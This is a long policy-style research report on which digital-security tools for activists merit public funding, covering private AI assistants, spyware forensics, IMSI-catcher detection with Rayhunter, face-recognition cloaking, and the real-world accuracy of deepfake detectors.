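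Neither app was safe enough for people who might go to prison over a message. Reviewers had found serious security flaws in Bitchat the previous July, and both apps carried a notice that no independent specialist had audited them. An internet freedom programme could fund audits fairly cheaply. OTF already pays for them and had planned to fund decentralised messaging in 2025. The work has to happen before a shutdown, when it seems least urgent. Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, reports that Freedom House recommends expanding satellite internet and funding circumvention tools. One budget line would not easily cover both, because supplying satellite terminals is closer to buying and smuggling equipment than to supporting software.

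### Private AI assistants

An AI assistant creates a privacy problem that a messenger does not, because the computer that receives a message must read it to answer. With an ordinary cloud service, encryption protects a prompt only until it reaches the company. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes such messages as sitting in the cloud as plain text, where they can be inspected or stored. The operator may keep prompts, uploaded documents and answers, along with account and payment details. The Human Rights Foundation warns that providers may log this material, use it to improve their models, or receive legal requests for it from authoritarian governments.

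Proxy services partly protect the privacy of AI use by forwarding questions from many users together, so that the AI company cannot easily tell who asked what. The company still receives the text, though, and a request to tidy up a witness statement may well identify the witness.

The most private option is to run an open-weight model on one's own device. The prompt never leaves the device, and the model works offline once downloaded. The difficulty is having enough memory for the model's weights. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model in the Qianyue surveillance tool, needs 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter and 16 GB at 16 bits.

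The 4 GB covers only the model's weights. The phone's memory also has to hold the operating system, the chat app and the text of the conversation, so a phone with 4 GB cannot run the model and one with 6 GB would struggle. This rules out many cheap phones, which a good number of people at risk own. A model with 3 billion parameters needs only 1.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits, but it will usually be less capable.

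The Human Rights Foundation acknowledges that personal devices cannot run models as intelligent as the leading cloud systems, but it considers smaller models good enough for many tasks and says the gap is closing quickly. It cites no tests of these models on the work activists do. Running a model privately also does not remove censorship built into it, as with DeepSeek.

A hardware-protected server offers a way to use a larger model without trusting the operator to behave. Maple AI, an open-source assistant from the company OpenSecret, is one example. Its central feature is remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. The process goes roughly like this:

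1. The server starts the program inside an enclave, a sealed part of the machine. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, explains that even the software managing the rest of the machine cannot see into the enclave's memory.
2. The enclave generates a pair of keys. The private key exists nowhere else and disappears if the machine restarts.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the enclave's public key and a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
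4. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code OpenSecret has published. Anyone can compile the published code and confirm that it gives the same hash.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can open it. The model answers inside the enclave, which encrypts the reply before sending it back.

Maple AI says that its published code keeps no logs and that neither its staff nor the cloud company's administrators can read users' data. If this is right, an order to hand over prompts would yield only encrypted data. If Maple were ordered to add logging, the change would alter the code's hash, and a user's app should then refuse to connect unless someone had altered the app too.

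Maple protects less than the phrase "end-to-end encrypted", which the Human Rights Foundation applies to it, might suggest. Signal encrypts messages between users' own phones, whereas one end of a Maple conversation is a rented server, and users have to trust the makers of its hardware, Amazon and NVIDIA. Attestation confirms which code is running but cannot show that the code is free of mistakes. Anybody can check it in principle, but most activists will rely on someone else having done so, and an independent audit would be worth paying for here too. The Human Rights Foundation has a stake in the recommendation, since its *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* (2025) lists Maple among the eight projects in its first round of AI grants.

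The two approaches also differ in cost and access. A user in the forum thread *Privacy using Maple AI* objected to paying $20 or more a month, which many people at risk could not afford unless a donor covered it. A local model costs nothing per question but needs a better device, and police who seize that device may find the conversations on it. A state can see connections to Maple's servers and block them. During Iran's blackout, people without a satellite link could not have used Maple, while a model already on a laptop would have kept working as long as there was power.

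## Can activists detect spyware or avoid facial recognition?

Encrypted messengers and private AI assistants offer little protection on a phone infected with spyware. Some infections depend on the owner tapping a link, but in a zero-click attack, the attacker sends data that exploits a flaw in an app such as Apple's iMessage. The owner doesn't have to do anything, and nothing appears on the screen. People at risk therefore cannot count on noticing an infection, and someone has to search the phone for traces.

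### How a spyware check works

The best-known tool for this search is the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), which MVT Resource Hub's *Mobile Verification Toolkit* dates to July 2021. Amnesty International's Security Lab released it as part of the Pegasus Project, an investigation into the spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. A check has three steps:

1. With the owner's consent, an investigator backs up an iPhone, or connects an Android phone to a computer and copies its apps and diagnostic data.
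2. MVT extracts records such as messages, call history and system logs, and puts them on a timeline.
3. It compares the records with a list of "indicators of compromise". These are traces that researchers have linked to known spyware, such as the web address of a server that attackers used before.

In Serbia, two journalists at the investigative outlet BIRN received suspicious Viber messages from an unknown number in February 2025. The messages linked to a Serbian-language domain that the Security Lab tied to Pegasus with high confidence, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). Such a link shows that someone tried to infect a phone, but other traces are needed to show that they succeeded.

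A clean result means only that nothing in the extracted records matched the list of spyware indicators. MVT's *Introduction* warns that public indicators can miss recent traces and give a false sense of security. Suppose spyware has infected the phones of 20 out of 100 activists, and the public list catches half of the infections. The check would flag 10 phones and clear 90, but 10 of those 90 would still have spyware.

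The records are also incomplete. *MoLIFE* (Sanna, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary backup leaves out deleted files, protected system data and the contents of many apps. Investigators can reach more by taking full control of the phone's operating system, but this alters the device and can make the evidence useless in court.

Expert laboratories also use indicators that they do not publish, presumably because spyware makers would change their servers if they saw them listed. MVT's developers say the software is not meant for people to test their own phones, and they direct activists to the Security Lab or to the Digital Security Helpline of Access Now, a digital rights group. Public money can pay for open code, but detection also depends heavily on private data and on people who know how to interpret it.

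Experts can also analyse spyware that is not yet on any list of known spyware. *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian nonprofit Osservatorio Nessuno, describes previously unknown spyware for Android phones and iPhones. Attackers spread it to Italian users through phishing, with some web addresses that imitated phone companies such as TIM and Vodafone. The nonprofit's analysts found the iPhone version still available in Apple's App Store and linked part of the infrastructure to Robco, an Italian company not previously known as a spyware vendor. Two of the addresses date from at least 14 November 2025, more than a year before the analysis appeared. A check against public indicators during that year would probably have missed them.

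### Recent cases

The largest recent group of confirmed cases is also from Serbia, where students have led anti-corruption protests since late 2024. *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026), from the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, counts at least 14 targets since the start of the year, including student activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor. Twelve of them contacted the foundation in August after Apple warned them of an attack. The foundation's analysts then found two infections with a new version of NoviSpy, Android spyware that researchers first discovered in Serbia in 2024.

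By early September, forensic analysis had confirmed infections for three of the 14 people. Two were the NoviSpy cases. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms the third, in which Pegasus infected a student's iPhone through a zero-click attack in December 2025 and January 2026. For the other eleven people, the evidence was Apple's warning, which Citizen Lab considers reliable enough that the owner should presume the phone is infected.

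The attackers needed physical access to install the new NoviSpy. Police had taken one student's phone during questioning, and a television channel had broadcast private Viber messages from the other infected phone. Amnesty's head of security research, Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, said that the makers of the new version had taken specific steps to keep experts from detecting it. A public list of traces from 2024 would therefore have been a poor guide for detecting spyware in 2026, even spyware that does much the same thing.

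In July, Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) reported that the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament, had been infected with Pegasus while he sat on the parliament's committee investigating spyware. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, had been hacked with Pegasus. Krapiva and Oribhabor's *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab also found evidence that Russian authorities had used a Cellebrite phone extraction tool on the activist Andrey Pivovarov.

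These cases cannot show how common spyware is, because they include only people who received a warning or had some other reason to ask for help. Apple's August warnings went to customers in 110 countries. The researcher John Scott-Railton says in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) that the public will never learn of most such warnings. The cases show how much the laboratories depend on Apple, whose warnings led 12 of the 14 Serbian targets to consult an expert. Even if a government paid for every spyware check in Serbia, it might not know which phones to examine first.

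Prevention may be cheaper than detection for people with recent phones. Apple's Lockdown Mode is a free, optional setting that restricts features attackers often exploit. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device with the mode on, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*. However, Apple is describing its own product, and it can only count attacks it has learned about. The SHARE Foundation recommends Lockdown Mode to activists, along with Advanced Protection, a similar mode on newer Android phones.

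Machine learning could in principle find spyware that nobody has studied by learning how a healthy phone behaves and flagging anything unusual, but evidence of a measured gain is hard to find. Sanna and colleagues propose keeping a live copy of a phone on another computer, where analysts could inspect protected files and AI could look for anomalies. Their case study covers copying data from Android phones but not detecting spyware. The method would also create a second copy of everything on an activist's phone that someone could steal or seize.

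False alarms would also be expensive, because someone with forensic training would have to examine each flagged phone. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of healthy phones, a scan of 10,000 phones, 20 of them infected, would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 20 real ones. Until someone measures how many extra infections such a detector finds, a fund would learn more by paying to test it than by paying to distribute it.

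### What Rayhunter has found

Police can also collect information from phones without infecting them. A fake phone mast, called a cell-site simulator or IMSI catcher, sends a stronger signal than the real masts nearby, so phones connect to it. Its operator can record the number that identifies each SIM card and later ask a phone company who owns the card. Some models can push phones onto 2G, an old network standard with weak security, and intercept ordinary calls and texts, though not Signal messages.

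The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, built Rayhunter, open-source software that looks for these devices. It runs on a mobile hotspot, and the first model it supported cost about $30, according to Help Net Security's *Rayhunter*. EFF's *Rayhunter* (2026) explains that the software reads the control messages between the hotspot and the mast. It raises an alert if the mast tries to move the hotspot to 2G or requests the SIM card's number in suspicious circumstances, and it saves a log the user can send to an expert.

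Volunteers have taken Rayhunter to dozens of protests in the United States, including large "No Kings" marches and pro-Palestinian demonstrations. By September 2025, EFF had seen no evidence of fake masts at any of them. It had more confidence in a few detections away from protests, at a cruise port in the Turks and Caicos Islands and in Chicago and New York, where alerts repeated over a couple of hours and then stopped. EFF had no second source to confirm the American cases.

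This negative result is informative because Rayhunter detected every attack when EFF tested it against a commercial fake mast. Still, US police may use other techniques that the software doesn't recognise, or volunteers may have missed the protests where fake masts were used. EFF's explanation is that fake masts are expensive and often require a warrant, while police have easier ways to find out who attended, such as licence-plate readers, location data from brokers and facial recognition. EFF advises protesters to worry more about these other methods.

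A different tool gave a less reassuring reading. In October 2025, *Protesters near Portland's ICE facility could have been surveilled* (Hernandez, 2025) presented an interview with Mikael Thalen, a reporter who had scanned signals outside an immigration enforcement building where people were protesting. He used Marlin, software from university researchers who had recorded 400 hours of normal traffic on two continents. In those recordings, requests for a SIM card's number typically made up less than 3% of a cell mast's messages and never more than 14%. Thalen saw three spikes to 18% within an hour, and readings were lower about 1,500 feet away.

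Thalen acknowledged that this evidence is circumstantial. Phones may also have to identify themselves again after losing coverage, so an overloaded network might explain part of the rise. The immigration agency did not respond to questions, and Portland's police said they had not used such a device. Thalen's equipment cost thousands of dollars, so few volunteers could afford to repeat the measurement. A fund, however, could buy a hundred Rayhunter hotspots for about $3,000 at the original price.

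Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, although the worst risks are elsewhere. Some of Rayhunter's rules raise false alarms in countries with working 2G networks. In April 2026, EFF was still looking for partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and for information on where running the software might be illegal. Even a correct alert leaves the user with a difficult decision, and EFF has no universal advice on how to respond.

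### How a system recognises a face

EFF advises protesters to wear masks to avoid facial recognition. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks, carried umbrellas and shone lasers at cameras in 2019, but Cevallos notes reports that police still arrested people after identifying them with the help of AI. In Russia, authorities use facial recognition to stop people who joined earlier demonstrations from reaching new ones, according to CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*.

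A facial recognition system first finds the face in a picture and crops the picture around it. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a vector that usually contains hundreds of numbers. Developers train the network so that photos of the same person produce vectors close together and photos of different people produce vectors far apart. To identify someone, the system measures the distance from the new vector to each stored one, picks the nearest, and reports a match if that distance is below a threshold.

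In a toy example with two numbers per face, suppose an activist's stored photo has the vector (1, 2) and a street camera produces (1.3, 2.4). The distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 reports a match. Lowering the threshold would make the system miss more people it should recognise, and raising it would make the system match more strangers by mistake.

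Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a list of 50 candidates may be enough for police to identify a suspect. In that case, a protective tool that only moves the right name from first place to tenth achieves very little.

### Why cloaking fails over time

Image cloaking makes small changes to a photo's pixels so that its vector moves. In the toy example, a cloak might move the activist's posted photo from (1, 2) to (4, 6). If a company copies the cloaked photo into its database, a street camera's later picture of the activist at (1.3, 2.4) is 4.5 away from it, and the system finds no match. The cloaking program adjusts the pixels in many small steps and checks how far the vector has moved. It can't run this check on the recogniser that police use, so it uses public ones, and the effect may not carry over.

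*Fawkes* (2020) reported that its normal cloak protected photos of one of its co-authors in 100% of tests against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and 0% against that of the Chinese provider Face++. Its stronger cloak succeeded in every test against all three. People had downloaded the tool more than 500,000 times by April 2021. *LowKey* (2021), the paper for a rival tool, objected that the tests against commercial services had used a gallery of only 50 images and that the changes to the photos were often visible.

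Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, they cloaked all of the person's online photos, showed the recogniser uncloaked pictures of that person, and recorded how often it gave the wrong name. A high error rate in the table means good protection.

| Cloak on the person's photos | Recogniser | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | WebFace, an ordinary public model | 8% |
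| Fawkes (two versions) or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77% |
| Fawkes (two versions) or LowKey | WebFace after training on cloaked photos | No higher than for the average user |
| Newer Fawkes | Celeb1M, the model it was built against | 100% |
| Older Fawkes on half, newer Fawkes on the rest | Celeb1M | 6% |

The team needed only the public cloaking tools to retrain WebFace. They cloaked photos of other people and taught the recogniser to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar vectors. Someone who runs a recogniser can also wait for a better one. The newer version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021, and LowKey failed against a recogniser that the team adapted from OpenAI's image model CLIP.

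Better cloaks can't protect a photo that someone has already copied, because the owner can't change the cloak on the copy, while the copier can run every future recogniser on it. As the last row of the table shows, people who upgrade can still be identified from their older photos. A single uncloaked photo also greatly weakens the protection, and governments that issue photo identity cards already have one of most adults.

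A cloak may even attract attention. The team trained a detector that picked out cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so almost every photo it flagged was cloaked and it missed almost none. The team tested the recogniser on tidy celebrity photos with one cloaking user at a time, which may have made its task easier, but counted only its first guess, which favoured the user.

Newer cloaks do better against existing recognisers. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, tested FaceCloak, which uses one photo to create a mask for all of a person's pictures. The searches started from a cloaked photo, as when police try to identify a face in a protest picture. With FaceCloak, the recogniser's top match was wrong in 85–88% of searches on average (compared with 77–82% for the best earlier tools of this type), and the right person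 was missing from the top five matches in 79–83%.

At those averages, the person's name still appears among the five candidates in roughly one search in five. If someone posted ten photos and each had an independent 80% chance of staying unidentified, the chance that at least one would reveal them would be almost 90%. The results for one person's photos probably aren't independent, but an activist who posts often still needs much better odds per photo than the average. A FaceCloak photo also doesn't change after posting, so someone can search it again with a later recogniser.

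Other recent work gives mixed evidence on whether cloaks survive ordinary handling of an image:

- *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) notes that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, can effectively remove protective noise from a photo.
- *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) found that common transformations could make protective changes ineffective. It studied protection against face editing, which is only indirect evidence about recognition.
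- *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that an image generator could reproduce a person's identity after filtering, again in a test of generation.
- *AEGIS* (2025) is the main contrary result. Its cloak for 3D avatars withstood two AI restoration tools completely. A less visible version let the system verify the person in 4.8% of attempts on average across 49 transformations, and in 15% under a full purification process.

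*AEGIS* shows that a cloak can resist a known set of transformations, at least on 3D avatars. It does not answer the objection about future recognisers. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025) adds that only a few methods work when the recogniser never saw the person's face in training, which is usually the case in practice.

Covering a face or replacing it entirely is a different approach, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude from their argument. A solid block over a face leaves future facial recognition software nothing to analyse there, although clothes or companions may still identify the person. Someone who films a protest can protect others this way before publishing the footage, but this doesn't protect anyone from the state's own cameras.

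### Which work deserves money

On this evidence, spyware forensics has a much stronger claim to public money than cloaking. When a laboratory finds an infection, the owner can stop using the phone and warn contacts, and the software's maker can repair the flaw. In *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026), Citizen Lab's Bill Marczak said that Apple's updates had broken the exploit used in the Serbian Pegasus case. Such updates protect even people who never asked for a check. Forensic findings also provide evidence for sanctions and lawsuits against spyware makers.

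Exposure has not stopped the attacks in Serbia, though. The BIRN case was the third time in two years that Amnesty had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society, and the largest documented wave came afterwards. By September 2026, courts had still not resolved the criminal complaints from the 2024 NoviSpy cases. Funders should expect forensics to help individual victims and build a public record, but be wary of promising that it will deter a government.

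A user cannot tell whether cloaking has failed, because the police do not let anyone test their recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would otherwise have stayed offline may post photos because they trust the tool. A self-service spyware app with only public indicators could mislead people in a similar way, so funders of MVT should also pay for analysts. At the $7,000 monthly stipend that OTF pays its researchers, one analyst would cost $84,000 a year, not counting equipment. Placing analysts in regional groups such as the SHARE Foundation would put them close to the people whose phones they need to examine.

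Rayhunter deserves a smaller grant for trials outside the United States, including legal advice for the volunteers. It is also reasonable to pay for simple tools that cover faces in footage. Cloaking should be funded as research for now, and a funder could hold back part of each grant until an independent team has tested the cloak against facial recognition systems released after it.

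## Can deepfake forensics show what is real in time to matter?

Covering faces in protest footage protects the people in it, but the footage achieves little if nobody believes it. Activists and journalists need to expose fakes made to discredit them and defend real recordings that officials dismiss as AI. Deepfake forensics is the set of methods for judging whether an image, recording or video was made or altered with AI. Some are programs that return a result in seconds, while others have to wait until an expert has time for the case.

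### How detectors work

Early detectors looked for physical and biological mistakes. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) lists unnatural blinking, odd mouth movements and posture, and visible seams where a new face met the original head. Such cues are useful because a journalist can point to them and readers can check for themselves. But generators have improved, and fakes with unnatural blinking are now much rarer.

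Most detectors today are classifiers, neural networks trained on labelled real and synthetic examples. Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute built one in two stages. Software crops the face from five frames per second of video, and the first network scores each cropped face. The second network uses the features of those frames, in order, to detect changes over time that a real face would not make. Most of the accuracy came from the first stage, so the evidence was usually in single frames rather than in how the face moved.

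Classifiers also pick up traces of particular generators. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, then expand it to full size with a decoder, which can leave a regular pattern in the pixels. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their company, BitMind, on images from 21 generators. It was almost perfect on every generator with such a decoder and did worst on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect the detector relies partly on the decoder's pattern, although it easily caught images from a few other generators without such a decoder.

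### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The best-known test on real-world material is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It draws on suspicious media that journalists, fact-checkers and later the public submitted to TrueMedia.org, the nonprofit that produced it, and on posts that X users flagged. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, taken from 88 websites and covering 52 languages. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' reports and looking for signs of manipulation.

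This is a harder test than a random sample of the internet, because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. But it is easier than a journalist's work in one way, because the team left out every item it couldn't identify as real or fake.

Chandra and colleagues ran nine open-source detectors on the collection, and most did hardly better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. The three image detectors' average AUC fell from 0.97 on the laboratory datasets in their original papers to 0.54 on the collection. The average fell from nearly 1 to 0.51 for audio and from 0.93 to 0.55 for video. The video drop is about 41%, although Chandra and colleagues' abstract puts it at 50%.

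Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the difficult recordings. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90%, but they base this on how often their labellers agreed, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

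Several things explain the drop:

- **New generators.** Richings and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98.7% of the fakes in one version of a dataset. It caught only 64.2% in the next version, whose fakes came from methods about six months newer. The newer version also included a new type of fake, so age may not explain the whole drop. After training on the newer version, the detector caught 99.2% of its fakes.
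- **Compression.** Social media platforms shrink and recompress what people upload, which wipes out fine traces. BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.94 on original face-swap images, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking. An older detector fell from 0.86 to 0.36 when the images shrank, so it then tended to rate real faces as more suspicious than fakes.
- **Language and sound.** Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained the audio detectors on part of their collection, accuracy was 7% lower for languages other than English and 18% lower with background music. Anyone can add music to a fake.
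- **Partial fakes.** Video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a clip were fake, and 17% less accurate when the fake part was something other than a face. That would be a serious gap if, say, someone added a weapon to real footage of a protester.

The evidence on faces missing from the training data is weaker. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference in image detection by skin colour, but their image detectors performed so badly that a difference would have been hard to see.

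Detectors can also learn accidental features of a dataset. If all the real pictures in a collection were compressed one way and the fakes another, a network can score well by recognising the compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. A funder should therefore give little weight to an applicant's claim of 99% accuracy on a standard dataset.

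### The best results from 2025 and 2026

Three more recent tests give a better idea of what detectors can do now. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) gathered 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, mostly in the United States, and tested academic, government and commercial detectors on them, along with chatbots that accept images. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 silent clips of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real ones.

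| Test material | Detector | AUC, images | AUC, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open-source, without retraining | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial, December 2024 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | BitMind, April 2026 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Political incidents, Lin and colleagues | Best commercial, September 2025 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Political incidents, Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
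| New video generators, Shykula and colleagues | Best of nine academic detectors | not tested | 0.70 |

The best tools are now fairly good at images, but video is still a problem. Because 82% of the political videos were fake, a program that always answered "fake" would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. Their AUCs suggest that a different threshold would have helped some of them, but a journalist with one urgent clip can't know which threshold to use.

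GPT-5's lead may not carry over to breaking news. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from searching the web. For a famous fake from 2024, the model may find an article that debunks it, but no such article exists for a clip that appeared an hour ago.

BitMind's result comes from the company's test of its own product, and the company published its testing code but not the model. The margin over the best commercial image detector of 2024 is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Miyachi and Uys also report a more practical measure, the share of fakes the detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of real items. At that threshold, it caught 58% of the fake images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 24% of the fake videos.

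The nine detectors in the DF26 test were all trained on a 2019 dataset of face manipulations. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single newer generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine, but did not improve on Kling 3.0. Retraining the detector on clips from another generator, LTX 2.3, made it slightly worse on average. Because nobody can be sure in advance which examples will help, it makes sense to collect them from many generators.

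Deepfake detectors can keep up with new generators if their developers can pay for it. On videos from recent generators, BitMind's detector improved from an AUC of 0.86 in its November 2025 version to 0.94 in its April 2026 version. The later version had trained on other output from those generators. BitMind obtains this output through a contest that pays people for fakes its detectors miss, which also rewards them for making better fakes.

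People cannot fill the gap just by looking carefully. In the DF26 study, an estimated 118 student volunteers watched five-second clips. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. They accepted one generator's fakes as real about as often as they accepted real clips, so they effectively could not tell the two apart.

### What an alarm is worth

As with spyware scans, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a fact-checking group receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real clips. It flags 45 of the 50 fakes, but also 95 of the 950 real clips, so only 32% of its 140 alarms are correct.

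The table compares this with three variations, using expected averages.

| Detector | Fakes among 1,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Right 90% of the time | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| BitMind's video detector at 1% false alarms | 50 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 55% |
| Two independent detectors, each right 90% of the time, both flag the clip | 50 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

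The second row shows why a detector is more useful after a journalist has set aside the clips with a clear and trustworthy source. In the third row, a strict threshold leads to fewer false accusations but misses 38 of the 50 fakes.

The fourth row is too optimistic, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) ran 150 images through three free AI classifiers. All three missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial service. A second opinion from a trained person was more useful than one from another classifier. A professional investigator working without any tool was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the best classifier. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time.

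Those figures come from one investigator and a small set of still images, many from older generators, so they do not contradict the poor human results on DF26's videos. They still support paying for trained people as well as software.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit, has organised that kind of help since March 2023 through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups send in clips that they suspect are deepfakes or that someone has publicly called deepfakes. WITNESS connects them with specialists in synthetic audio, video or images, who run their own tools on the clips and give an assessment. The pilot drew on about 40 experts from research groups and companies, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The experts looked at dozens of clips and investigated six high-impact cases in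 depth.

WITNESS promises local journalists a "timely assessment" in its *Expression of interest* form, but this is an aim, not a measured response time. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* points out that a deceptive clip only needs to reach its audience before it can be verified. If a fake confession appears the night before a vote, an analysis a week later may correct the record but not the result. Any public grant to such a service should require it to publish how long users wait for an answer.

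WITNESS reports that in 36% of the cases it analysed, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result. It attributes this partly to heavy compression and a lack of representative training data. Experts may still have reached a conclusion in some of those cases by other means. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force takes some of the hardest cases, so the tools could fail less often on ordinary clips.

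*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes several cases in which recording conditions affected how well detection tools worked. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to work. Loud music interfered with the analysis of a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. In a supposed walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, the radio had changed the frequencies of the voices so much that the recording no longer resembled anything in the detectors' training data. But a fake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president was easy to analyze, because one person spoke clearly to the camera with no background noise.

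The Force's experience led WITNESS to write TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection). TRIED is a checklist rather than a set of test clips, though WITNESS calls it a benchmark. It is based on cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and experts. Its criteria include whether a tool can handle compressed and noisy files, works across languages and groups of people, explains its results, and is affordable and easy enough to use for the people who need it.

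The demand for explanations seems well founded. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they struggled to interpret confidence scores, and Rettinger and colleagues found that classifiers could mislabel fakes as real with high confidence. A journalist needs to know which part of a clip looks wrong, and whether the tool was trained on that language or type of file. A checklist can't establish how often a tool is right, but a funder could test this with the collection that WITNESS built with Microsoft and Northwestern University. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes more than 50,000 items, with a few from each of many generators, and Microsoft's page for the collection lists an update in spring 2026.

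TRIED also describes a more specialised detector, which compares a suspicious clip with verified recordings of one person. This could suit a prominent dissident whom a government repeatedly impersonates, but it would help a student activist who has rarely appeared on camera much less.

### When officials call real footage fake

Much of the material sent to the Force is real. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts concluded that the video was authentic but found it hard to provide evidence. An expert can show manipulation by pointing to it, but finding none may only mean that the tools missed it. The journalists detained in San Luis Potosí faced a similar claim from the governor, with their liberty at stake.

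A classifier's "real" label is weak evidence that an image is real. DecopyAI, one of the free classifiers that Rettinger and colleagues tested, labeled 93% of the real images as real but caught only 48% of the fakes. Given 100 real and 100 fake images, it would label 93 real images and 52 fakes as real, so only 64% of the images with that label would be real. That would not persuade a hostile official or a careful editor.

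Older forensic filters can make real images look fake. InVID-WeVerify, a free browser plugin, highlights irregular noise and compression in a picture and leaves the user to interpret them. The investigators who used its filters caught more than 80% of the fakes, but judged only 14 of the 37 real images to be real. In one case, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background made a genuine photo look manipulated. An official who wanted to discredit a real photograph could run it through the plugin and publish the output as evidence of manipulation.

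The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* notes that iPhone features such as Portrait Mode and Night mode already use AI to improve photos, and that Android phones have similar features. A detector could therefore correctly find signs of AI in a genuine photograph of a police beating and badly mislead people into thinking the photograph is fake.

Traditional reporting often provides better proof. The TrueMedia.org labellers began by searching for the original source and checking whether it was trustworthy. A second recording from another angle, or the original file from the person who filmed, can settle a dispute that no classifier could. Reporters need time and contacts for this work, and new models don't give them more of either.

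### What journalists can use from publicly funded work

The European Union and the United States have both funded deepfake forensics, with very different results for journalists. The EU-funded InVID-WeVerify plugin is available to anyone with a browser. Besides forensic filters, it offers reverse image search through several search engines, a magnifier and software that reads text in pictures. These simpler tools help reporters find where a picture first appeared and are probably the safest part of the plugin for someone without forensic training. The test by Rettinger and colleagues covers the plugin's filters, not vera.ai, a later EU project on verification tools.

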